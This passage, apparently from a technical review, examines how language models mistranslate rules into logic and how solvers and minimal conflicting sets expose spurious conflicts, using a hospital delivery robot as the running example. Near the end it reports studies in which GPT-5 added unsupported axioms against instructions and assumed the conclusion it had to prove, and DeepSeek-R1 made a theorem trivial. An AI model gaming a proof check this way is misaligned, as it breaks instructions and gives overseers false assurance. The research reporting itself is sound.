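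GPT-6-Luna got 132 of the 200 policies right when it wrote them directly, and 178 with the AutoCedar system. In AutoCedar, the model translates each requirement separately, and a reviewer approves the translations. In these tests, the reviewer was another language model. A program combines the approved translations into a "floor" of requests that the policy must allow and a "ceiling" that it must not exceed. The model then writes the full policy, and a solver checks it against both. If the policy fails, the model receives feedback on whether the policy was too strict or too permissive and rewrites it.

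Three of the 200 runs did not finish. Of the 197 completed policies, 19 were wrong even though the solver had approved them, because the floor or the ceiling was a mistranslation. In 16 cases the floor included requests that the reference policy denies. In two cases the ceiling excluded requests that the reference policy allows, and one case had both faults. The ceiling was therefore too strict for only 3 of the 197 policies (1.5%). Those three could leave a planner without a plan that it should have had, while the other 16 would let through plans that break the rules.

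The result is encouraging about false conflicts, but Vatsa and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the 68 errors the model made when it worked directly. They also note that their prose is more explicit than real requirements documents. On requirements for a healthcare system called iTrust, direct generation decided 51 of 189 requests correctly, while AutoCedar decided 179 of 181 correctly. Each total covers only the requests the method's vocabulary could express. GPT-6-Luna is the newest model named here, but not the strongest available.

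Several other studies found models omitting requirements. One requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lets only the user who started a call talk; the other users can only listen. The models' formulas often covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Yu and colleagues got no candidate rules from two of the eight sections in the airline's policy and four of the twelve in the retailer's, though some of those sections may not contain any rules.

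*Formalize, Don't Optimize* describes an audit of 750 wrong answers to scheduling, routing and similar puzzles, produced by solver programs that GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote. All 750 came from mistranslations, and in 38% the model had silently dropped one or two constraints. But the audit covered only programs that returned an answer. An overly strict program may return none, so this method would tend to miss the errors that cause false conflicts.

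There is also evidence of models adding requirements. In *Know Your Limits*, five models translated clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic, along with statements about those clauses. The solver Z3 then checked whether each clause implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open. One clause only obliged each party to return materials on request, but its translation included the invented obligations mentioned earlier, which outlast the contract. It also added axioms about permissions and further duties to return things. The prompt had instructed the models to write out legal assumptions, so it encouraged some additions.

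The study doesn't count the invented axioms, but its error table suggests that missing information was the bigger problem. With all five models, Z3 more often wrongly left a question open than wrongly settled it. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it wrongly left 25% of all examples open and wrongly settled 8%. This evidence is indirect, because a question can also stay open when the model uses different names for the same thing in the clause and in the statement.

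The direction of the errors may depend on the model's task. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) had models, including GPT-5, revise existing safety rules instead of translating them. The models tended to tighten numerical limits and sometimes added constraints, which led to many unnecessary restrictions. A planner whose prompt stresses safety might therefore get more false conflicts than AutoCedar's results suggest.

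### From one rule to forty

A small error rate per rule adds up over a rulebook. Suppose that a rulebook has 40 rules, and that the model makes each of them too strict with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The 2% is an assumption, a little below the rough estimate for lost exceptions in NormBench. All 40 rules escape this error with a probability of 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The chance that at least one rule is too strict is therefore

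1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

With 100 rules, the chance would be 87%. With 40 rules, it would fall to 5% only if the model made no more than about one rule in 780 too strict.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the rules in a rulebook share a vocabulary. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who shares an album with her band. If the model records that a user is a "band member" but not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album. Every rule that mentions band members will then have the same fault.

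The chance that a rulebook contains at least one bad rule depends heavily on how correlated the errors are. If each of the 40 rules has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one bad rule is 2% when all the rules always fail together, and 40 × 2% = 80% when no two ever do. The average number of bad rules is 0.8 either way, so clustered errors affect fewer rulebooks but produce more bad rules in each one they affect.

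A shared error can even hide a conflict that a single error would have revealed. Suppose the model translates "emergency" as "cardiac arrest" in both R1 and R2, and the hospital receives an emergency order for morphine for a patient with a broken leg. R1 now requires a second signature, which takes ten minutes, but R2's five-minute deadline no longer applies. The solver therefore finds a plan and reports no conflict, and the morphine arrives nine minutes late.

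Errors can also recur when a model translates the same rule again. Yu and colleagues kept only rules that a majority of their five runs produced. When they switched off the check for self-blocking rules but kept the majority vote, the rule that blocked authentication still passed the vote. Each model also repeated a mistake with the airline's insurance clause. Five candidates from the smaller model attached the clause to a tool that lacks the necessary input, and five from the frontier model attached it to a different tool that also lacks it.

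People can make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues compared the model's version of a set of airline rules with a hand-written one, and both contained the same error about basic economy. Agreement between two translations is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Familiar problems are one likely source of shared mistakes. In the *Formalize, Don't Optimize* audit, 16% of the errors arose because a model recognized a well-known type of problem and wrote down the standard version instead of the one described in the text. For example, one problem involved a buyer who needs to visit only enough markets to complete a shopping list, but the model used the template for a tour that visits every stop. Different models have learned many of the same standard problems, so they could easily add the same requirement that isn't in the text.

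Some errors vary with the wording. Chen and colleagues gave models the same laws in the original Chinese and in official English translation. Even the most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced trees with different structures for the two versions more than 60% of the time. When the structures differ, at least one must be wrong, unless the translation changed the law or the text allows both readings.

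### How many conflicts are false?

None of these studies measures what share of infeasible verdicts are spurious, which a planner would need to know when it receives one. *Know Your Limits* comes fairly close, because it checked whether the formulas for a clause contradicted themselves, but it counted those cases together with missing and broken code as "invalid" output. The invalid share ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore had no self-contradictory clauses left after the checks, although it had up to three chances to fix code that failed. A single clause also offers fewer opportunities for contradiction than 40 rules that interact with deadlines and staff schedules.

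The share of infeasible verdicts that are spurious depends on the planner's workload as well as the translation error rate. Suppose the hospital robot receives 10,000 orders in a year and the translation of R1 omits its exception. The faulty formula conflicts with R2 only on emergency orders for controlled drugs. If there are 50 of these, the one mistake causes 50 false conflicts, and the other 9,950 orders don't reveal it. If the hospital also has 10 genuine conflicts that year, such as two emergencies at once, then 50 of the 60 infeasible verdicts are spurious, or 83%. With 200 genuine conflicts instead, the share would be only 20%.

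## Finding the rules that clash

The verdict "unsat" applies to the whole rulebook, even when only two of its 40 rules clash. To find those two, a program looks for a *minimal conflicting set*, a set of formulas that cannot all hold together, though the rest can if any one is removed. This is known in the solver literature as a minimal unsatisfiable core. The same rulebook can have one minimal conflicting set of two rules and another of seven, because minimal does not mean smallest.

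Suppose the language model makes two of the earlier errors in one translation of the hospital's rules. It drops the emergency exception from R1 and writes R3 so that every pharmacist must approve each order. It translates R2, the five-minute deadline, and R4, the escort rule, correctly. When the emergency morphine order for the surgical ward comes in, the solver finds no plan.

### Deleting one rule at a time

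The simplest way to find a minimal conflicting set is to try leaving out each rule in turn. The program takes a rule and asks the solver whether the others are still unsatisfiable without it. If they are, the program discards the rule for good. If the others become satisfiable, the program puts the rule back. It then moves on to the next rule, working only with the rules it has not discarded. Sarkar used this method, known as deletion filtering. In the hospital it runs like this:

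| Rule left out | Rules still in | Solver's answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | R2, R3, R4 | unsat | discard R1 |
| R2 | R3, R4 | satisfiable | put R2 back |
| R3 | R2, R4 | satisfiable | put R3 back |
| R4 | R2, R3 | unsat | discard R4 |

The result is {R2, R3}. One pharmacist is off duty for an hour, so it is impossible to get every pharmacist's approval and still arrive within five minutes.

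One pass is enough. The program put R2 back because R3 and R4 were satisfiable without it, and discarding more rules later can't change that, since any subset of a satisfiable set is satisfiable. Every rule that remains is therefore necessary for the conflict. The pass takes one solver call per rule, so 4 calls here. If the solver returns "unknown", the program should put the rule back. The final set will still conflict, though it may contain rules that aren't necessary for the conflict.

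The order of testing determines which conflict the program finds. If it starts with R4 and works backwards, it discards R4 and R3 and is left with {R1, R2}, which conflict because the second signatory also arrives too late for the deadline. The program is more likely to discard rules it tests early, so a designer who wants to see the doubtful translations should test the trusted rules first.

Sarkar describes deletion filtering as the simplest relative of QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004. QuickXplain splits the rules into two halves and checks whether the first half alone is unsatisfiable. If it is, the algorithm discards the second half after a single solver call. Otherwise it holds the first half fixed while it searches the second half for rules that the conflict needs, then holds those rules fixed while it searches the first half. Each search splits its rules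 again. For a conflict of k rules among n, this takes at most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k solver calls. Finding two clashing rules among 1,024 would take at most about 40 calls, compared with 1,024 for deletion, but if nearly all the rules take part in the conflict, QuickXplain can need twice as many calls as deletion. It also accepts a ranking of the rules, which controls which conflict it returns. In *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020), Rodler published the first proof that the algorithm works and remarked that people regularly have trouble seeing why.

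### Why the smallest removal can blame the wrong rule

If the goal is only to produce a plan, a planner can instead look for rules to remove. A *minimal correction set* is a set of rules whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, where removing only some of them would not be enough. The hospital's rules have two such sets. The first contains only R2. Without it, the robot can wait for the signature and all the approvals and deliver the morphine at minute 64. The second contains R1 and R3, and removing both lets the robot deliver the morphine at minute 4. Removing only one of them leaves the other in conflict with the deadline.

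Removing rules restores feasibility exactly when the removed rules include at least one from every minimal conflicting set, because otherwise one of those sets remains whole. A hitting set is a set that shares a member with every set in a collection. The minimal correction sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicting sets. If the minimal conflicting sets are {R1, R2} and {R2, R3}, the minimal correction sets are {R2} and {R1, R3}. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) states this relation and also the reverse, that the minimal conflicting sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. In the example, a set that hits both {R2} and {R1, R3} must contain R2 and either R1 or R3, which gives back the two conflicting sets.

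The relation goes back to *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987), which aims to find the broken parts of a device from its design and its behavior. In one example, a circuit of five gates that adds binary digits gets both output digits wrong. A single broken gate would explain the error, and so would either of two different pairs. Reiter counts all three as diagnoses, because none includes an unnecessary gate, and suggests further measurements to choose among them. The theory does not rank one broken gate as a better explanation than two.

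To find all the diagnoses, Reiter's procedure takes one conflicting set, removes each of its members in turn and looks for a conflict in what is left. If it starts with {R2, R3}, removing R2 leaves a feasible rulebook, so {R2} is a correction set. Removing R3 instead leaves the conflict {R1, R2}, and removing R1 as well gives a second correction set, {R1, R3}. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that the published procedure can miss diagnoses, and corrected it.

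A planner that removes as few rules as possible will drop R2, the only rule in either conflict that the model translated correctly. The patient then waits 64 minutes for emergency morphine, although a plan that obeys all four written norms would deliver it in four minutes.

Choosing the smallest removal makes sense if every rule is equally likely to be wrong. If each has a 2% chance of an error, independently of the others, an error in R2 alone is 49 times as likely as errors in both R1 and R3. But the chances are rarely equal. R2 is a short rule with a number in it, while R1 has an exception, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested often missed exceptions. If the chance of an error is 40% for R1, 10% for R3 and 1% for R2, errors in both R1 and R3 are about seven times as likely as an error in R2 alone.

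Additional translation errors make R2 look more like the faulty rule. If the model had written ten rules that each delay the robot too long, each would conflict with R2. Removing R2 would resolve all ten conflicts, but the correct fix would be to repair the ten formulas. A strict deadline appears in so many conflicts because it exposes errors in other rules.

### What a minimal conflicting set proves

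Every spurious conflict involves a formula that is too strict. The earlier proof of this applies to each minimal conflicting set separately. The overly strict formula is R1 in {R1, R2} and R3 in {R2, R3}.

This result can save a reviewer a lot of reading. If every formula in just one minimal conflicting set matches its text, the conflict is not spurious, no matter how many errors there are in the rest of the rulebook. If the facts are also right, the conflict must be either a drafting fault or genuine.

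A minimal conflicting set doesn't show which of its rules is wrong. Sarkar had a language model translate a roster problem for six workers over five days, and the solver found the first translation unsatisfiable. The set consisted of a requirement to staff the final day and six caps, one on each worker's work. Only the staffing requirement was stricter than the text.

A conflicting set can also contain a single rule. When two emergencies come in at once, two applications of R2 clash, so the set is {R2}, even though the model translated R2 correctly. If the program writes R2 as a separate formula for each order, the minimal conflicting set consists of the two deadlines, and a reviewer can see which orders are competing.

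*Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, 2022) points out that a minimal conflict doesn't explain why its members clash. It proposes adding to the explanation the smallest change that would remove the conflict, such as a deadline one hour later. In the hospital example, {R1, R2} would disappear if the deadline were 14 minutes, and {R2, R3} if it were 64. The 64-minute figure points to the off-duty pharmacist, which raises the question of why the robot needs that person's approval.

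### More than one conflict

Each deletion run finds one minimal conflicting set, but there may be many. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal conflicting sets and minimal correction sets to explain to lay users why a plan cannot meet all their goals, and notes that the number of either can grow exponentially. For example, if 20 rules form ten separate clashing pairs, there are ten minimal conflicting sets but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal correction sets, because a correction can remove either rule from each pair.

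A planner that looks at only one conflict may stop too early. If it finds {R2, R3} and repairs R3, the solver still returns "unsat", and a second search finds {R1, R2}. This does not mean that the repair of R3 was wrong or that the remaining conflict is genuine.

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a system that plans the steps of a modular production line in a laboratory and uses language models to explain infeasible requests and propose changes. One request contained two independent problems: a depth of 2 mm, when the drilling module accepts 5 to 10 mm, and a station that the conveyor does not serve. The solver reported the second problem only after the user had approved a change that fixed the first.

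The same request shows that a feasible result doesn't prove a repair was right. In two of five runs, the system proposed changing the destination to the station where the transport started. This would make the formulas consistent, but the plan would leave out the transport the user had asked for. The language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are old by now, but the solver wouldn't warn a stronger model about this error either.

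### Facts and time limits outside the search

A search for conflicting rules can return only formulas that it is allowed to remove. Sarkar's program keeps the facts of a problem in a fixed base and tests only the constraints that the language model wrote. If someone entered the trip to the surgical ward as six minutes, as in the earlier example, R2 conflicts with the fixed facts on its own, and deletion returns {R2}. If the program also treats the travel time as a removable formula, it returns both R2 and the travel time, and a reviewer can check both.

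The planner should also run the solver on the base alone before searching. If the facts in the base contradict each other, the solver will find no solution no matter which rules the program removes, so deletion will discard every rule and return an empty set.

The base can also include an unstated assumption that plans have a time limit. This matters most for rules about the order of events, which designers often write in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). A finite trace is a sequence of events that ends, as a plan does. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) adapts four methods to extract conflicting sets from such rules. The fastest method returned the smallest set of the four in only about half the cases, so its output may include rules that the conflict doesn't need. Deletion can remove these rules, and it takes much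 less computation on the extracted set than on the whole rulebook.

Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas*, went further and used a program to list all the minimal conflicting sets. In one of their examples, one formula requires a condition to hold five steps after the start, and another requires it not to hold then. The two formulas contradict each other, but each is satisfiable alone. If the program considers only sequences of at most three states, neither formula can hold, so it falsely reports each one as a conflict by itself. Ielo and colleagues therefore check every candidate again with a solver that has no length limit, and if the candidate is satisfiable, they let the program search longer sequences.

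The hospital could run into the same problem. If a norm requires a nurse to check on the patient an hour after each emergency delivery, a planner that plans only 30 minutes ahead cannot satisfy it. The error is in the planner's settings, but a minimal conflicting set will contain only the norm.

### From a formula back to its sentence

The reviewer then compares the clashing formulas with their source text, so each formula needs a link to the words it translates. If a program returns only "formulas 17 and 31", the reviewer has to guess which sentences they came from. Yu and colleagues' system stores the policy sentence word for word with each rule and shows it to the agent whenever the rule blocks a call. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor for rules that robots and other systems should follow. When the solver proves that some of the rules conflict, the editor uses the proof to highlight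 the cause in the rules themselves.

Vatsa and colleagues tag every sentence of a requirements document, using its headings and position, before any language model processes it. Each formula is labeled with the tags of the sentences it came from. If a reviewer rejects a formula, only that formula's sentences go back to the model, and the other formulas remain approved.

Linking each formula to one sentence does not reveal missed exceptions. Suppose the hospital's rulebook states the signature rule in one section and exempts emergencies in another. If the model misses the exemption, R1's formula will still match the only sentence it is linked to, and a reviewer who follows the link will approve it. The program should therefore also list the sentences that are not linked to any formula. Vatsa and colleagues' AutoCedar system comes close to this. It records which requests each sentence of the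 document constrains, treats the remaining sentences as guidance for interpretation or as carrying no requirement, and requires a reviewer to approve the record.

### Conflicts that a designer can find in advance

Some conditions can never hold together, so a designer can look for such conflicts before the system runs. AutoCedar does this before the model writes an access policy. For each way of gaining access, a solver checks whether the conditions allow at least one request. If they allow none, AutoCedar deletes conditions one at a time until a minimal contradictory set remains. It then stops and reports the set or, in an optional round, returns it to the model for correction.

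In the musician's album example, band members may download any track that is not under embargo. If the model also added the condition that the track *is* under embargo, the minimal set would contain the two embargo conditions but not band membership. The same kind of search would miss the error in the hospital's R1, because R1 conflicts with the deadline only in some situations.

Checks made in advance can also miss conflicts because they cover too few rules at a time. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, note that an earlier tool for their rule language compared only two rules at once. They used a solver to check whole sets of rules instead. In nine case studies, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others wrote 233 rules for systems such as care robots and drones, and the solver helped them find 62 problems.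 Only some of these were conflicts, as the total also includes redundant rules and gaps.

Checking one rule at a time misses even more, including pairs like the one Yu and colleagues built, in which each rule blocks the action that would release the other.

Suppose that a pharmacist must check an order's draft label before approving the order, and that staff may print the final label only after the approval. The model calls both of them "the label" and writes two formulas:

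A: the pharmacist approves an order only after someone has printed the label.

B: staff print the label only after the pharmacist has approved the order.

A blocks approval until there is a label, and B blocks the label until there is an approval. Neither rule blocks the event it waits for, so checking each rule separately finds no problem. A solver that receives only A and B won't report a conflict either, because both rules hold if nobody approves or prints anything. The deadlock appears only when the formulas also require the robot to deliver the order and R3 requires approval before it leaves. With the delivery in the fixed base, the minimal conflicting set is {A, B, R3}. Any two of these rules can be satisfied together, so checking pairs would also miss the conflict.

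A program can find such deadlocks by listing which actions are possible. It starts with the actions that no rule blocks at the outset, then repeatedly adds any action that those on the list would release, until there are no more to add. Any action still missing can never happen, provided the program knows everything that can release it. This also works when any one of several actions would release the same rule, as with the online retailer's two ways of looking up a customer, because only one of them needs to be possible. In the pharmacy, approving the order, printing the label and leaving for the ward would all be missing from the list, and running deletion on the rules that block them would return A, B and R3.

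## Comparing the clashing formulas with their source text

Once a program has found a minimal conflicting set, a person, a language model or another program can compare each formula in it with the sentence it translates. If the set is {R1, R2}, the reviewer checks only two sentences, however long the rulebook is.

The reviewer only has to check whether each formula forbids something its source sentence allows. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula *complete* if it admits everything the user intends, and *sound* if it admits nothing else. A spurious conflict requires an incomplete formula, so the reviewer doesn't need to check for soundness. R1 without its exception is incomplete because it forbids a robot from leaving with unsigned emergency morphine, which the sentence allows. No program can check the match with certainty, since only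 the user knows the intended meaning, but several methods come close enough to be useful.

### Showing the model which formulas clash

The cheapest way to review the formulas is to have the model that wrote them do it. Sarkar tested this on 77 problems of seven kinds, including timetables, seating plans, duty rosters and coloring puzzles. There were 63 problems with a solution and 14 without, and a separate program that used no language model worked out the correct answers. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V3.2, translated the problems into formulas. Whenever the solver found no solution, the model received feedback and could revise its formulas, up to three times.

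One version of the feedback was only a notice that the solver had found no answer. The other listed the formulas in a minimal conflicting set, with instructions for the model to correct or remove any formula that misstated the problem, or to leave the formulas alone if the problem really had no solution.

With the second version, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a false solution to only one of the 14 impossible problems, compared with the 11 mentioned earlier. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). When Sarkar asked the same model for answers directly, without a solver, it gave no false solutions. The bare verdict had led the model to change correct formulas.

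In the six-worker roster, the feedback led the model to correct the overly strict staffing requirement, and the solver returned a valid roster on the next run. In the four-point coloring puzzle, the feedback listed only the rule about neighbors, which DeepSeek-V3.2 had weakened when it received the verdict alone. This time the model judged that the rule matched the text and left it unchanged, so the system correctly reported that there was no solution.

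Sarkar attributes the improvement to the conflicting set, but the second message also told the model that leaving the formulas unchanged was an acceptable answer. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In the coloring puzzle, this permission may have mattered more, because the conflicting set contained only one rule and the model had already identified that rule as the obstacle.

The choice of feedback made no significant difference to Gemma, the stronger model. It gave no false solutions with either version, and solved 69 of the 77 problems with the conflicting set and 68 without it (p = 1.0). The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from one model and 14 problems, and today's best models may not need the conflicting set.

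The 12 problems that Gemma got wrong before any repair were the 12 duty rosters in the test. Rosters require counting, since each day needs enough workers and no worker may exceed a limit. Given the conflicting sets of formulas, Gemma repaired four of the 12 and didn't break any correct translations. Sarkar notes that a different prompt might have done better. Still, many workplace norms also require counting, such as "at least two nurses on every shift", so a reviewer should check those formulas especially carefully.

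Gemma did best when asked to reason step by step in words, without a solver. It got 76 of the 77 problems right, including every roster and every impossible problem, and missed only a coloring puzzle with 90 points, which the solver got right. Reasoning in words doesn't prove that no solution exists, so it can't replace the solver. It could still help check an infeasible verdict. If the model finds a plan from the text alone, the reviewer can look for the formula that rules the plan out.

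### Translating the formula back into words

A second check turns the formula back into an ordinary sentence. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model receives the formula without the original rule and describes it in words.
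3. In a third call, the model translates that description into a new formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. If it proves that there is none, the rule passes.

If the formulas disagree, a model diagnoses which translation went wrong and redoes it, along with any later steps. The researchers applied the method to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. After up to three rounds of repair, 79% to 86% passed. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly and nearly always attributed them to the first translation. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations instead, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the hunting and fishing rules passed.

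Passing is only moderate evidence that a formula is right. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that had passed had a flaw, as did three of the 11 that had failed. In the other eight failures, the first formula was right and a later step lost the meaning. All four flaws were small, such as a wrong limit or scope, but a single wrong limit can make a deadline impossible to meet.

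The check can also pass a faulty formula, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the model drops the exception from R1. The second step then describes the formula as "Every controlled drug needs a second signature before it leaves the pharmacy." The third step turns this into the same faulty formula, the solver confirms that the two are equivalent, and R1 passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission can survive this way. *FOL-Proof*, the study of 3,000 translations mentioned earlier, also tested round trips on formulas with one planted error. With small open models, the round trip rejected only 22% of the faulty formulas in one test and 16% in another.

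It is therefore better to also compare the description with the original sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does this for rules that control AI agents. The model that writes the description doesn't receive the original sentence, so it can't fill in an exception that the formula lacks. In the hospital, a pharmacist who doesn't know formal logic could read both sentences and see that "except in an emergency" is missing from the description.

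Automating this last comparison is harder. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each description with its original rule. Across all their experiments, it classed about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's check as unrelated to the original or contradicting it. It was least useful for finding descriptions that were too strict, the kind of error that causes false conflicts. It labeled 22% of the rules that passed and 16% of those that failed as "strengthened". The descriptions were often wordier than the law, and the model wrongly classified the extra words as extra requirements.

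Rules with exceptions can fail the round trip even when the first formula is right. Exceptions were one of four recurring patterns among the 26 rules that no repair method could fix. The second step would restate an exception as a positive rule, and the third step would then translate it with the opposite meaning. A failed round trip on such a rule is therefore a reason to read the formula, but shouldn't by itself trigger a repair.

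### Looking for the missing exception

Some omissions are easy to find by searching the text. In the trees that Chen and colleagues use, an exception adds a "not T" condition to the general rule. This condition acts as a guard and points to the exception's words. A program can therefore report any exception phrase that lacks a matching guard, without understanding the phrase.

Applied to R1, the check starts from the words "except in an emergency". The general rule should contain the guard ¬emergency(o), and a separate branch should permit an emergency order to leave without a second signature. If the model has dropped the exception, nothing in the formula points to those words, and the program reports R1. The same check would treat the earlier errors as follows:

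| Error | Result |
| --- | --- |
| R1 lacks its exception | Reported, because no guard points to "except in an emergency" |
| R1 applies only to emergencies | Reported, because the guard must be "not an emergency" |
| A nurse must confirm each order by phone | Reported, because no words in the text support the condition |
| R1's guard covers only cardiac arrests | Missed, because a guard points to the right words |
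| R3 requires every pharmacist's approval | Missed, because no exception is involved |
| R4 applies to every ward | Missed, because "to the isolation ward" is not an exception phrase |

The check also distinguishes the two hospitals described earlier, for which the solver gives the same result. The rulebook contains wording with no matching guard in the formulas if the model dropped the exception, but not if the hospital never wrote one.

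The result depends on finding the exception phrases. The frontier models in NormBench missed more than a third of them, and a model that misses an exception while translating may miss it again while checking. A program should therefore search for words such as "unless", "except", "notwithstanding" and "provided that" independently of the model. This search will raise some false alarms, since "provided that" can also introduce an ordinary condition, and it will miss "This rule does not apply to emergencies" unless someone adds that wording to the list. Requiring every condition in a formula to match words in the source text also flags the unwritten conditions that a sensible translator adds, such as the requirement that the airline's check and cancellation concern the same reservation.

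The format lets a translator mark a passage as ambiguous when two exceptions overlap and the text doesn't specify which takes precedence. Annotators did this for about 9% of NormBench's items. A planner that receives such a tree could ask the rule's authors which exception should apply.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often the check finds a dropped exception, but they tested whether the trees help models answer legal questions. On questions where an exception decided the answer, adding a tree raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 26% to 32%. On all questions about rules with exceptions, its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worse with the trees on both sets of questions. A tree can expose a missing guard, but a model may still build the wrong tree or misuse a correct one.

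### Checking a translation without a language model

*FOL-Proof* checks a language model's translation of a sentence into logic without asking a language model for the verdict. It parses the sentence with an English grammar that linguists wrote by hand and derives the readings it allows. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula, and a solver checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If it is, the program certifies the translation. It rejects the translation only if it has searched every reading it can handle and found no match. It abstains if the search is incomplete or the sentence is too complicated.

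The program was very accurate on suitable sentences. In three tests with planted errors, covering more than 64,000 formulas, it accepted every correct formula and rejected every faulty one. On translations produced by language models, it agreed with the reference verdicts at least 99.7% of the time on all four benchmarks. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 99% of the correct formulas when it judged long sentences directly, but also accepted half of the faulty ones. The study didn't test frontier models as judges.

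Abstentions are the main drawback. In a reasoning test, the program allowed an answer only if it had certified every sentence involved. All the answers it allowed were correct, but they covered only 26% to 70% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. A planner checking a conflict would abstain less often, because it needs certificates only for the clashing rules. Suppose each rule has a 90% chance of being certified, independently of the others. The chance of certifying both rules in {R1, R2} is then 0.9², or 81%, compared with 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, for all 40 rules in a rulebook.

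The supported English is still too limited for most norms. It excludes words such as "must" and "may" and does not fully handle time. The program would probably abstain on R2, "An emergency order must reach the ward within five minutes", and on R3, which combines "must" with "before it leaves". Someone would first have to extend the fixed rules to cover obligations and deadlines.

Even then, a certificate would show only that the grammar allows a reading. If the program certified the reading of R3 in which the same pharmacist must approve every order, the hospital would have a false conflict whenever an emergency order came in after that pharmacist's shift. The program made a similar mistake in 42 test cases, where it certified "not all As are B" as a translation of a sentence of the form "As are not B", which people normally understand to mean that no As are B.

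The program can also help a model repair its formulas. The researchers took 500 rejected translations and gave a model up to three attempts at each. When told only that its formula was wrong, the model fixed 4.8% of them. It fixed 22.8% when given a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when given the closest formulas that the grammar allowed. In the last case the model could copy an acceptable formula, so a person should still check that the chosen reading is the intended one.

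### Repeated misreadings and invented exceptions

A language model that reviews its own translation can repeat the misreading that caused the error. If it translated "emergency" as "cardiac arrest", it may judge that the sentence and the formula agree. A different model can miss the error too. In one case described by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed the error. In another case, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was about the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 gave both the same formula, after writing in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. The later proof didn't change the formulas, so comparing the two stages didn't reveal the error.

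Independent retranslation, in which several models translate the same sentence and a solver compares the results, has the same weakness. If two formulas differ in meaning, either one is wrong or the text is ambiguous. But agreement doesn't prove that a translation is correct, since the shared mistakes described earlier are not unusual. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more in their errors, so choosing only strong models may make the problem worse.

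The opposite risk is that a reviewer finds an error that doesn't exist. In the example of the two simultaneous emergencies, the second order can't arrive before minute 12. Every formula matches its text, but a model required to identify a faulty one might suggest that R2 must have an exception for when the robot is already out. With that exception, the solver returns a plan and no longer reports the genuine conflict. One patient still waits 12 minutes for a drug, and nobody with authority has decided which patient it should be.

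Models sometimes change the formulas when a proof attempt fails. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 translate a problem in one step and prove the result in another, with instructions not to alter the translation, but in some runs it added unsupported axioms. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analyzed, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove. On problems where it added axioms in only some runs, those runs took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), which suggests that the additions tended to follow failed proofs. When GPT-5 could translate and prove in a single step, it usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A planner that keeps requesting another attempt may therefore encourage unsupported changes to the formulas.

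Studies of code review have found a similar bias. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models rejected many correct programs when the prompt asked them to judge the code, explain the verdict and propose a fix. The problem persists in some newer models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test of hardware designs in which twelve current models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs.

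If similar rates applied to norms, the planner could mistake genuine conflicts for translation errors. Suppose that three correct formulas clash and the reviewer judges each one independently. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 2% of correct formulas would reject at least one of the three with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. At a rejection rate of 59%, the probability would be 1 − 0.41³, or about 93%, and the planner would treat nearly every such conflict as a translation error.

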